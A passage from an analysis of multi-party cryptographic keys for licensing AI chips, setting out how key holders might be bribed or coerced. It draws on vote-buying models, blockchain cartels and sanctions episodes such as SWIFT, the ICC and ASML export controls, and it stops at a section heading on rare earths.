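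Key holders could trade signatures in the same way. A state that wanted a licence for a doubtful data centre could promise to sign for another state's doubtful one in return, and no money would change hands. Each decision might look reasonable by itself. The pattern would appear only in a record of who signed what, which multisignatures provide.

Theory gives some reason to think big holders might stay out of such a cartel. In a model by Yeo and Zhang, validators can agree to ignore others' blocks and divide the excluded validators' rewards. Each is better off joining, because those who don't join may be the ones excluded. The model also includes a large penalty for excluding so many validators that outsiders notice, so a cartel must include enough validators to escape detection. Jiang and colleagues studied the effect of this requirement when a few validators are far larger than the rest.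 Like Yeo and Zhang, they assumed that validators join in random order and that any who arrive too late get nothing. In simulations based on Ethereum's distribution of stake, once the cartel needed about 5,800 of the 10,040 validators, the largest validators as a group did worse than they would have if everyone had been honest.

Jiang and colleagues point out that concentration might therefore discourage this kind of attack. But the result depends on the random order, and they acknowledge that large validators might bribe their way to the front. States would choose their partners deliberately, and a great power would be unlikely to join its own bloc late.

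### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that observers cannot match withdrawals with deposits. The Treasury could punish people and companies within its jurisdiction, even though it had no power over Ethereum's rules.

Many validators don't assemble their own blocks. Specialised builders compete to offer the most profitable block, and intermediaries called relays pass the offers on. Several relays announced that they would exclude transactions that broke the sanctions. At first these relays supplied more than 80% of all relayed blocks, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). The figure leaves out blocks that validators built for themselves, so the relays' share of all blocks was lower. Their share later fell as relays without such a filter won more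 business.

The filters also missed some forbidden transactions. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) found that, of the four self-declared compliant relays it examined, only Flashbots had let none through by early November. When the Treasury updated its list on 8 November, none of the four adapted promptly. The filtering delayed forbidden transactions but did not exclude them. If each block independently had a four-in-five chance of leaving out a transaction, its sender would wait an average of five blocks, or about a minute.

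The delay was short because a single willing block producer can include a transaction. To exclude Tornado Cash completely, validators with more than half of the stake would have had to reject blocks that contained its transactions. A chip licence that needed five of seven signatures would be much more fragile, since three holders who followed one government's list could stop it.

Even so, the sanctions hurt Tornado Cash. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked its use on three blockchains until June 2025 and found that activity fell sharply and the pools for large sums emptied first. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but users did not come back. A developer or cloud company that lost its chip licences for two years might not get its customers back either, even if the holders later admitted a mistake.

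### When corruption pays

In 2018 the economist Eric Budish argued that the security of a blockchain has a price that rises with the value of attacking it. His argument concerned Bitcoin, where participants, called miners, compete with computing power instead of deposits. In simplified form, suppose that an attack lasts A blocks and yields V, and that miners receive a reward R for each block. Anyone can enter the business, so competition raises the miners' total spending to about R per block. An attacker who wants a majority for the whole attack must therefore spend roughly A × R, and loses money only if

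R > V / A

If the prize is 1,000 and the attack takes ten blocks, the network has to pay at least 100 for every block to deter an attack, even if none ever comes. Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, extended this framework to proof of stake. They found that security costs as much as before, although the cost is now money that validators cannot use for anything else. Restricting the number of participants did not lower it. By that reasoning, keeping a short list of approved key holders honest costs no less than keeping an open network honest, at least if money motivates the holders.

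Slashing can improve the odds, because an attacker may lose a whole deposit and not only the cost of a few blocks. Let D be the value of all deposits, f the fraction that the attackers must put at risk, and s the chance that the network actually destroys it. The attack doesn't pay if

f × D × s > V

On Ethereum, D was about $69 billion in late November 2026, so a third of the stake was worth about $23 billion. That third had been worth about $32 billion a month earlier, before the price of ether fell by 28%. The cost of corrupting the network fell with the price, although the network's rules and its validators' honesty had not changed. V can also come from outside the network. Yang and colleagues show that an attacker could profit from bets in financial markets, which the protocol cannot detect or confiscate.

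*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out when s can be high. The protocol must make contradictory histories very expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. The paper proves that no protocol can do this if honest participants may be offline and the attacker has half of the resources. It is also impossible if messages can be delayed without limit and the attacker has a third, because the attacker can sell its stake before anyone discovers the contradiction. But if honest participants stay active and messages arrive within a known time, slashing can work against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake.

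Their successful protocol needs proof that identifies the culprits, and the honest participants must receive it before the culprits can cash out. They must then agree on the punishment. These conditions translate fairly directly to chip keys. A small, fixed group of holders could meet the last two, since governments can reach one another within days and a deposit can stay locked for years. Proof would be harder to get. Two contradictory chip rules would prove that somebody had signed both, but a licence for a secret data centre wouldn't provide such proof because it wouldn't contradict anything else the holders had signed. A bloc large enough to sign rule changes alone could also refuse to sign its own punishment, or sign a pardon, unless someone outside the quorum controlled the deposits.

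The value of winning an AI race is an even greater problem. In Aarne and Petrie's model, continued cooperation is worth 1. If winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a state that breaks the agreement wins 70% of the time if there is no catastrophe, then breaking it is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26. To remove the temptation, the state would have to risk losing a deposit worth 0.26, about a quarter of what it expects from the agreement.

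Even this assumes that the others could always collect the deposit. A state that had won the race might be powerful enough to keep its money, and after a catastrophe confiscation would hardly matter. The deposit would then count only in the 27% of cases in which the state lost the race without a catastrophe, and it would have to be worth about 0.96, nearly the full value of the state's future security. No government is likely to hand over that much. Deposits may still deter smaller abuses by officials or companies seeking money, such as selling one licence to a smuggler.

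### What changes when the holders are states

Anyone with enough money can buy ether and become a large validator, often without giving a name. Seats on a chip key would not trade on an exchange, and their holders would be known. An outsider could not accumulate a third of the votes, either quietly or in the open as Sun did on Steem, and an injured state would know whom to retaliate against. Governments also have non-financial aims, which may make them harder to bribe with cash but more willing to lose money for an ally.

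On the other hand, a chip key would have far fewer holders. Attacking Ethereum takes stake worth billions, but an attacker could use a 5-of-7 chip key by winning over five governments, or block its use by winning over three. Lido's share fell as new money came in, which required nobody's consent. Concentration among states wouldn't correct itself in that way, because new holders could join only if the existing ones agreed.

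The biggest difference from chip keys is that a blockchain's users can recover after an attack succeeds. Ethereum's guide describes people as the last line of defence. Users can agree to abandon the dishonest history, copy the blockchain from an earlier point and destroy the attackers' stake in the new version. The guide warns that this would be painful and disputed, but Steem's users left for Hive within three weeks of losing the vote. Chip owners could not switch in this way, because Petrie's chips accept only the public keys that the manufacturer wired into them. They would have to replace the hardware. Only states with their own chip factories could do that without a supplier's permission, and even they would need years.

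## How outsiders buy holders' votes

An outsider who can't buy a seat among the holders of a chip key can still pay the holders to sign or refuse. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that bribing five holders can cost far less than bribing one. Under certain conditions, an outsider can win a committee's vote for almost nothing, even if every member opposes what the outsider wants.

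### A large promise that costs almost nothing

An outsider can buy votes by promising each holder a large sum only if that holder's vote is decisive. A longer working version, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of a property developer who wants to build on a green that three neighbours own together. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes. Any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so no vote was decisive, and the developer wins the vote and pays only three pennies in total.

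Suppose nine holders share a chip key, any five can sign, and a rule change would cost each holder $1 billion. A buyer promises each of them $1.001 billion for a decisive signature and $1 million for any other signature. Each holder then faces this choice:

| Other holders who sign | This holder refuses | This holder signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | No gain or loss | Gains $1 million |
| Exactly 4 | No gain or loss | Loses $1 billion, receives $1.001 billion |
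| 5 or more | Loses $1 billion | Loses $1 billion, receives $1 million |

In every row, signing leaves the holder $1 million better off than refusing, so each holder signs whatever it expects the others to do. All nine sign when five would be enough, so no single refusal would change the outcome. The buyer therefore pays only $9 million, and the holders lose $9 billion between them. If one holder owned the whole key, the buyer would have to pay it more than $1 billion, over a hundred times as much.

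The buyer could even leave three holders out, because any one of the other six could drop out and five would remain. The record would then show six signatures and three refusals, which would look like an ordinary disagreement. Dal Bó finds that the same method can produce a narrow majority, a large one or a unanimous vote, so an observer can't tell from the pattern of votes whether somebody bought them.

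Requiring all nine holders to sign defeats the method, because every signature is then decisive and the buyer would have to pay every holder in full, about $9 billion in total. But unanimity also makes refusals very cheap for an outsider to buy. If two holders take the buyer's offer and refuse to sign, neither refusal is decisive, since the other would have been enough to block approval. Assuming that a wrongful refusal would also cost each holder $1 billion, the lowest prices are as follows.

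| Signatures needed | Price of a wrongful signature | Price of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | $2 million | About $9 billion |
| 5 of 9 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 7 of 9 | $8 million | $4 million |
| 9 of 9 | About $9 billion | $2 million |

### What the buyer needs

These prices are so low partly because the model assumes that the buyer can see how each holder voted and that the holders believe the buyer will pay. If exactly five holders signed, the buyer would owe them $5.005 billion, so holders would not believe a smuggler who made this offer, though they might believe a rich state. No court would enforce the promise, but Dal Bó suggests that a buyer who deals with many committees over the years would want a reputation for paying.

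The holders must also be unable to make binding agreements with one another. If they only promise each other to refuse, each still gains $1 million by breaking its word. But if they could fine each signer $100 million, the buyer would have to cover the fines, and the price of six signatures would rise from $6 million to just over $600 million. Dal Bó thinks party discipline acts as such a penalty in legislatures. An alliance could do the same among states, so the loyalties that help a bloc collude without a buyer may also make its members more expensive to bribe.

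Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, after the bribes have been offered, on whether to require unanimity for the decision. If any one member can impose unanimity, the buyer must compensate everyone, but if all of them must agree to it, the buyer need only compensate one member, who then blocks the change. Holders of a chip key could not easily use this defence, because a chip that accepts five signatures will go on accepting five, whatever the holders have agreed.

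The price is much higher if the buyer can't set a separate reward for decisive votes. To be sure of getting five signatures by offering a flat sum for each, the buyer must fully compensate five holders, which costs about $5 billion. That assumes everyone knows what each holder would lose. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) assume instead that each member knows only its own loss, and find that the buyer can exploit the members' uncertainty about one another.

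In their example, a committee has three members and two votes are enough. Each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To be sure of two particular members, the buyer must pay each of them 1, a total of 2, because either might have the largest possible loss. Bribing all three is cheaper. A member with a loss of v weighs the bribe against v times the chance that its vote will be decisive. If the other two accept whenever their own losses are below v, that chance is 2v(1 − v), and the expected loss from voting yes is

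v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

This is at most 8/27, which it reaches when v is 2/3. A slightly larger bribe to each of the three members therefore persuades them all, for a total of about 0.89.

The same calculation for nine holders, with a quorum of five and losses of up to $1 billion, gives about $145 million each, or a total of $1.3 billion. The total rises to $2.1 billion for a quorum of seven and $9 billion for unanimity. Adding holders helps less. Doubling their number to 18, with a quorum of ten, raises the $1.3 billion total by only 43%, because each holder is less likely to be decisive. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that small committees cost more to buy if the members vote one after another, which would be easy to arrange for a chip key.

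### When a rival is also bidding

If an outsider buys holders' votes to target a state's chips, that state could try to buy the holders back. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) study a contest in which one buyer bids first and the losing side always gets a last chance to respond. They show that the first buyer may spend less by buying more votes than it needs.

Suppose the nine holders don't care about the measure itself, five of them must sign it, and a rival of the buyer would pay up to $300 million to stop it. If the buyer has only five holders, the rival needs to win back just one, so the buyer must pay each of the five $300 million to keep the rival from outbidding it. If the buyer has more than five, the rival must win back more than one and has to divide its money among them.

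| Holders bought | Holders the rival must win back | Price per holder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 6 | 2 | $150 million | $900 million |
| 7 | 3 | $100 million | $700 million |
| 8 | 4 | $75 million | $600 million |
| 9 | 5 | $60 million | $540 million |

Buying only some of the holders is sometimes cheapest. If three of the nine each wanted a further $120 million before they would sign at all, the buyer would spend least by buying seven holders, for $820 million in total. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out when the smallest and largest coalitions form, and found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for the smallest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction in their reply but still expected bare majorities to be rare where buyers compete.

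The first buyer in the table must spend $540 million to overcome a rival with $300 million. A higher quorum raises that amount. If seven holders must sign, the rival never has to win back more than three, and the buyer's cheapest plan costs $900 million. A rich state can therefore protect itself by bidding, provided that it hears of the bribes in time, which secret offers may prevent. Dal Bó notes that competition between buyers ends almost-free capture in his model, but that such capture can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

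### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

Governments don't publish what they pay for votes, so researchers look for money that arrives when a country's vote becomes valuable. The UN Security Council is a good place to look because ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A developing country's vote suddenly gains value when the country joins the council and loses it on a known date, when its term ends.

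*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received while serving on the UN Security Council with the aid they received at other times. The US data cover 1946 to 2001 and include 5,425 country-year observations. US aid rose by an average of 59% while a country was on the Council, but this estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8%, which could easily be chance.

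The increases were larger when the Council mattered more. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, they received almost 170% more, and UN aid rose by 53%. For a typical developing country in one of these busy years, this meant about $45 million extra from the United States and $8 million from the UN, at mid-1990s prices. The exact size depends on the method, and Kuziemko and Werker's 2004 draft put the increase in American economic aid in such years at 77%.

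Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, not the year before, and fell back almost as soon as the country left. This timing counts against two other explanations, that a seat attracts aid by drawing attention to a country's needs and that a country wins both the seat and the aid because its influence is growing. Among the UN agencies, UNICEF, the children's fund, showed the clearest increase. It has had American directors since 1947, and its aid to Council members rose by 63% in important years.

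World Bank and IMF lending shows a similar pattern. In two studies published in 2009, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined World Bank projects in 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and IMF lending to 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. They were also more likely to take part in an IMF programme, and there was some evidence that their IMF loans came with fewer conditions. Easier conditions can be a valuable favour, but they don't show up in aid totals.

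The link between Council seats and aid has held up fairly well. *Foreign aid funnel?* (Reynolds and Winters, 2016) tested the results in a 2014 book by Vreeland and Dreher by shuffling the dates of countries' terms to create many false histories of Council membership. The real history mostly gave different results from the false ones, which suggests that the usual statistical methods were not just finding patterns in noise. Bashir and Lim (2013) question a different claim, that aid given for votes explains why temporary members later do badly in politics and economic growth. They found the same poor outcomes in members whose aid had not risen, which undermines that explanation but not the evidence that aid rises.

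None of these results shows that the money changed a vote. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and that governments avoid votes they expect to lose. The resolution to authorise the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote. Some of the aid may have gone to countries that would have voted the same way without it.

The money also doesn't benefit everyone in the recipient country equally. Misum (2022), a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that while a country is on the Council, regions that share the leader's ethnicity receive more World Bank projects and larger commitments than in other years. This favouritism is mostly in the Bank's ordinary lending arm, and less in its arm for the poorest countries, which follows stricter rules. If a country holds a chip key, the price of its vote may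 therefore depend on what its leader would lose. If a bad rule would cost the country $1 billion but the leader would bear only a tenth of that loss, $100 million spent in a region that shares the leader's ethnicity might be enough to buy the vote.

### Whaling votes and the seabed election

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which takes three quarters of the votes to lift. Over the following decades, a number of small Caribbean, African and Pacific states joined the Commission and voted with Japan, which wanted to resume whaling and gave many of them aid. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official told Australian radio that diplomacy and aid were Japan's main tools for winning support. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

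In a 2015 study of the International Whaling Commission, Christian Dippel found evidence that Japan gave more aid to countries that joined its voting bloc. Aid that follows a change of vote is stronger evidence of vote buying than aid to existing allies, but it might still reflect a wider improvement in relations. In 2006, Japan's side won a non-binding declaration against the moratorium on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. It never came near the three-quarters majority needed to lift the moratorium, and Japan left the Commission in 2019. The high threshold probably protected the moratorium better than any check on aid did, though it would have protected whaling equally well if the rules had originally allowed it.

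Any state can join the International Whaling Commission, so a buyer can recruit new members as well as pay existing ones. A chip key with a fixed list of holders would not have this weakness unless the holders could vote to admit others.

In 2024 Leticia Carvalho of Brazil ran against Michael Lodge, the British secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep seabed outside national waters. Kiribati had nominated Lodge for another term. *The New York Times* reported an allegation that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested Carvalho withdraw in return for a senior job at the Authority. Other allegations concerned payments for delegates' travel and for the overdue dues of member countries, which can lose their votes if they fall behind. Lodge denied wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly proved that votes were bought. Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34.

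Even if unproven, these allegations suggest inexpensive ways to influence a key holder. A buyer could offer the holder's ambassador a job, or pay to keep a poor state's signing facility running.

### Secret votes and open votes

A secret ballot hides how each holder voted, which a buyer must know to offer the cheapest bribes. A buyer who learns only the result can still pay for it, but must promise five of the nine holders full compensation, which raises the price from $6 million to about $5 billion. Dal Bó adds that a buyer who learned the number of votes on each side could design complicated offers that might lower the price again, though they would be fragile. A body that used secret votes would therefore do well to publish only the result.

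Secrecy also protects a holder that takes a bribe. When votes are open, a minister who signs a harmful rule may lose office, and the buyer has to compensate for that risk. If being seen to sign costs each holder $100 million, buying six open votes costs about $600 million, still far less than buying secret ones. In Dal Bó's model, secrecy never makes bribery cheaper, because he assumes that the public punishes every member when it can't tell who was responsible for a bad decision. If the public punishes no one instead, open voting protects better against bribery once being seen to sign costs a holder more than about $830 million.

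Open voting also lets the public remove corrupt members and keep honest ones, so a committee may improve over time, an advantage that a single price doesn't capture. Dal Bó thinks open votes suit representatives whose public is well informed and able to punish them. He recommends secrecy where public pressure is weak or pushes members towards a narrow local interest. The public would often struggle to judge a vote on AI chip firmware, which favours secrecy.

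Even a suspected vote buyer may prefer secret ballots. Japan, which was suspected of buying votes at the Whaling Commission, repeatedly proposed them there, arguing that small states needed protection from anti-whaling campaigners, who could threaten their tourism. Secrecy would have made it harder for Japan to check how its supporters voted, but it would also have made supporting Japan less risky for them. Japan's opponents narrowly defeated the proposal in 2006.

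A secret ballot protects against bribery only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. A shared chip key could not easily guarantee this. An ordinary threshold signature hides which holders signed, but a holder who wants to be paid can let the buyer's agent watch it vote, or give the buyer its share of the key. If every holder must sign, a valid signature shows that they all did.

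A holder's own government also needs to know how its officials used its key share. It might arrange to see this while hiding it from other states. That would help against an official who took a bribe, but not against a government that did. It would also keep the evidence from the country's parliament and press, which are the most likely to object. Technical proof of who signed can help determine who sees what, but each added witness can confirm a bribed vote to the buyer.

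### What would pay for a chip-key vote

A buyer would probably offer a key holder something more useful than aid. A state that makes AI chips or hosts large data centres could offer chips, computing time or early access to a powerful model. The buyer can cut off computing time and model access the day a holder stops cooperating. A holder who needs them every month therefore has a reason to keep signing, and the buyer doesn't have to risk a large payment in advance. A security guarantee could be worth more than any of these to a state with a dangerous neighbour, and it might never appear in a budget.

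Studies of aid may understate the danger because they leave out guarantees, jobs and favours from private companies. They also measure the price of a vote on the UN Security Council, where the United States already has a veto and needs a temporary member mainly to reach nine votes or to gain legitimacy. A holder's signature that exempted a country from worldwide limits on AI could be worth far more to that country. Even in Kuziemko and Werker's data, the price of a vote rose steeply when the Council had important business.

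In other ways the aid studies may overstate it. The recipients were developing countries. $45 million was a significant sum for many of them, and most of the conflicts before the Council were far away. The holders of a chip key would probably include rich states whose own economies depended on the chips. If a leading AI chip costs around $30,000, $45 million would buy 1,500 of them, too few to tempt a state that already has large data centres. Paying for a signature would also be harder to disguise, because a sudden gift of chips just before a disputed licence would look more suspicious than another road or school.

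The easiest votes to buy would probably be those of small states that held full shares of the key, had few data centres of their own and wanted many more. Their governments would lose little from a rule that hurt the large AI developers, and a buyer could greatly increase their computing capacity by giving them a tiny fraction of its own. Giving such states a share makes a scheme more representative, but if their votes count towards a low quorum, it also makes it easier for a buyer to get enough votes.

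## How a great power coerces other holders

A buyer has to pay every holder that accepts its offer, but a state that makes threats only has to carry out the threats that fail. In the earlier example of nine holders and a quorum of five, a buyer could get a rule approved that cost each holder $1 billion by paying out $9 million in total. Suppose a great power instead threatens each holder with $1.001 billion of harm for a decisive refusal and $1 million of harm for any other refusal. As with the bribes, every holder does better by signing. All nine sign, so the great power has nobody to punish and spends nothing.

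The holders must believe the threat, however. A threat that large is believable only from a state that controls something the holders need.

### Hubs in the world economy

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can come to have such control. It describes the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are banks, cables and companies. New users tend to join the node that most others already use, so a few nodes grow into hubs that are hard to avoid. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

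A state with power over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. If chip licence requests passed through a shared server, the state that controlled it could learn how many chips each owner was running and could hold the requests back. Nvidia took a step towards the panopticon effect in November 2026, when it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use software that can track the location of its processors for US government audits, The Business Times reported.

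Farrell and Newman argue that to coerce others through a hub, a state needs physical or legal control over it, as well as laws and agencies that can give it orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union could act against it only when all the member governments agreed on sanctions, and the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. The United States was home to the companies that ran much of the internet, but it had few legal tools for making them exclude anyone, so it mostly used them for surveillance. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one state to cut off a buyer.

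Critics accept the mechanism but doubt how often it works. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) warns that commentators apply the term "weaponized interdependence" to almost everything, and notes that Russia's attempts to use its gas pipelines against its neighbours had uneven results. States also struggle to control the effects. Washington neither expected nor intended its measures to nearly bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In the same book, which Lawfare reviewed, Thomas Oatley considers why financial sanctions brought Iran to negotiate but had less effect on stronger powers such as Russia.

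Later work has narrowed the idea. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a leading share of a market. His examples are the dollar, which is used in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia, which has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Beaumier and Cartwright, in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide the chip industry into four networks (design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find that a state can be central in one and marginal in another. Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about American power in 2019, but by 2025 they were arguing that the United States had to adapt to a world in which other countries had chokepoints too, as Farrell recounts in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

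### Putting the holders in order

The designer of a shared chip key can use these ideas to estimate which holders a great power would pressure first. The first step is to list what each holder depends on.

| Exposure | What to find out | What a great power could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Where the officials who sign have their bank accounts, relatives and travel plans | Sanctions on named people |
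| Signing hardware | Where it stands, and who supplies and updates it | Seizure, surveillance or an end to updates |
| Money | Which currency and payment systems the holder needs | Exclusion from banks |
| Chip supply | Who sells it AI chips and the tools to make them | Export controls |
| Security | Who protects it and shares intelligence with it | Withdrawal of that help |

Exposure is only part of the calculation. A holder will give in if

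q × H > L

where H is the harm threatened, q is the chance that the great power would really inflict it, and L is what the holder loses by giving in. If the harm is 10, the chance is one half and giving in costs 4, the holder gives in. If its voters would punish it for yielding and raise that cost to 6, it holds out.

Threatening a holder also harms the great power. If carrying out the threat would do the great power 20 units of damage, the holder has a one-in-ten chance of defying the threat, and the threat alone does 1 unit of damage to trade and trust, the expected damage is 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3 units. Suppose that similar estimates for seven hypothetical holders are as follows, with A as the great power.

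| Holder | Situation | Price to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | The great power itself | 0 |
| B | Small ally that keeps its signing hardware in A | 1 |
| C | International body whose staff need A's currency | 2 |
| D | Ally that relies on A for its defence | 4 |
| E | Trading state with several suppliers | 9 |
| F | Client of a rival power | 30 |
| G | Rival great power | 100 |

To get a signature, A needs the t cheapest holders, including itself. To block one, it needs the n − t + 1 cheapest.

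| Signatures needed | Price of a wrongful signature | Price of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 of 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 46 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 146 | 0 |

The average effort needed to coerce a holder is about 21, but with a quorum of five A can block with an effort of 3. Making G twice as hard to coerce would raise the average to 35, but would otherwise change only the effort needed to get a unanimous signature. Raising the effort needed to coerce B from 1 to 5, perhaps by moving its hardware home, would double the effort needed to block at a quorum of five, from 3 to 6.

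The designer should repeat the exercise for every great power, because G would rank the holders differently. Adding up the figures for each holder can also overstate the protection. If B, C and D all rely on one payment system, a single threat against its users might move all three, for a total of 4 instead of 7.

### Iranian banks and SWIFT

The SWIFT case shows how a great power can make an unwilling body refuse service to others, as it might coerce a key holder into refusing to license a third country's chips. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT's network. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a campaign group led by prominent American policymakers, demanded that SWIFT expel them. On 2 February a Senate committee approved language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, which had its own worries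 about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services for the listed banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman record that lifting this ban became a priority for Iran in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

The United States and the EU agreed in 2012, so the episode does not show whether either could have prevailed alone. The answer became clearer in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and the EU wanted to keep it. In August the EU updated its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. SWIFT still suspended Iranian banks in November, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. The French oil company Total had already abandoned a large Iranian gas project.

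The blocking statute failed because companies risked far larger penalties from the United States than from Europe. A German company that broke the statute faced a fine of up to €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas had paid about $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaching American sanctions. A company could also avoid the fine by saying it had left Iran for commercial reasons. European governments then set up INSTEX, a separate channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

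SWIFT depended on member banks that could not do without dollars, and a body holding chip keys might likewise depend on companies that cannot do without American chips. A government is harder to intimidate than a cooperative of banks, but the EU's support did not help SWIFT resist, and support from a key holder's allies might be no more effective.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

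The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's staff over its investigations of Americans and Israelis and its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the court's 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026).

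The sanctions had effects well beyond the United States. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards. The Slovenian judge Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that her accounts with Apple, Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal and others had disappeared overnight without warning, and the Georgian judge Gocha Lordkipanidze could not send money home to pay a relative's carer, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele* (2026), which relays a report in The Times. Realtid's *Stängda konton* (2026) reports that European banks closed accounts although American law did not necessarily bind them. The banks feared exposure to the sanctions, much as the Ethereum relays did over Tornado Cash. Sanctions law was enough to make internet companies a chokepoint against a short list of named people, although Farrell and Newman had thought in 2019 that the United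 States lacked the means to use them that way.

Even so, the judges have not visibly given in. The court says it will continue its work, and its warrant for Netanyahu stands. In 2021, a year after an earlier round of sanctions, its prosecutor set aside an investigation of American soldiers in Afghanistan, but President Biden had already lifted those sanctions, and the prosecutor cited limited resources. The sanctions may still have deterred prosecutors from opening some cases, which the public record would not show.

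The judges' resistance suggests that exposure is a poor measure of willingness to comply. ICC judges serve a single nine-year term, so they do not need to win re-election, and yielding to a threat would damage the reputation their careers depend on. If the staff of holder C proved as stubborn, and the effort needed to coerce C rose from 2 to 20, forcing a wrongful signature at a quorum of five would take 34 instead of 16. Blocking would still take only 5, because A could coerce D instead.

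In the summer of 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would press member states to leave the International Criminal Court. Venezuela and Chad soon announced that they would leave. Three other members had announced their departures before his campaign, making five within a year. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. A temporary licence lets the court's suppliers continue for 180 days, and the State Department said it wanted to give member states time to meet American concerns, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). For an international body that held a chip key, the equivalent would be a deadline for its member governments to replace the staff or cut off their funding.

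### Chipmaking tools and the Match Act

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the smallest features on chips. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that the Dutch government stopped the first EUV sale to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted older kinds of equipment. Neither country did everything Washington wanted. Japan was resisting wider controls by April 2024, according to the Defense News opinion article *NATO foreshock runs deep, through the Netherlands to China* (2024).

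In October 2023 the United States unilaterally began to control two more ASML models because they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had trouble getting permits from two governments. The Netherlands settled the matter in September 2024 by adopting the American wording in its own rules (tportal, *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, 2024, citing Reuters). The Dutch government regained formal control of the exports by making the same decision Washington had already made. A key holder might likewise adopt a great power's decision and sign under its own name, mainly to avoid the embarrassment of being overruled.

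The Match Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would set deadlines for this method. American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment concerned and then 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to match American controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (2026). If the talks failed, the United States would extend its rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called this reach "unacceptable" in November. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue from China in 2025.

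ASML gained a concession, possibly because of the objections. According to The Business Times, Congress had softened a ban on servicing machines in China into a requirement for American permission by 3 December, when the bill cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence package. An ally with a valuable company may therefore be able to bargain over the details. But Washington would still decide whether to allow the servicing, and the bill had not yet become law.

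The pressure on the Netherlands over ASML's machines is the closest precedent for pressure on a state that holds a chip key, because it involves the same industry and many of the same governments. It may understate the danger, because a chip with a licence that lasts days leaves its owner, and any holder that wants to help, much less time to respond. The Netherlands could take months to negotiate, and Chinese factories could keep running ASML's machines for 12 to 18 months before a lack of maintenance reduced their output.

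### Rare earths and Nexperia

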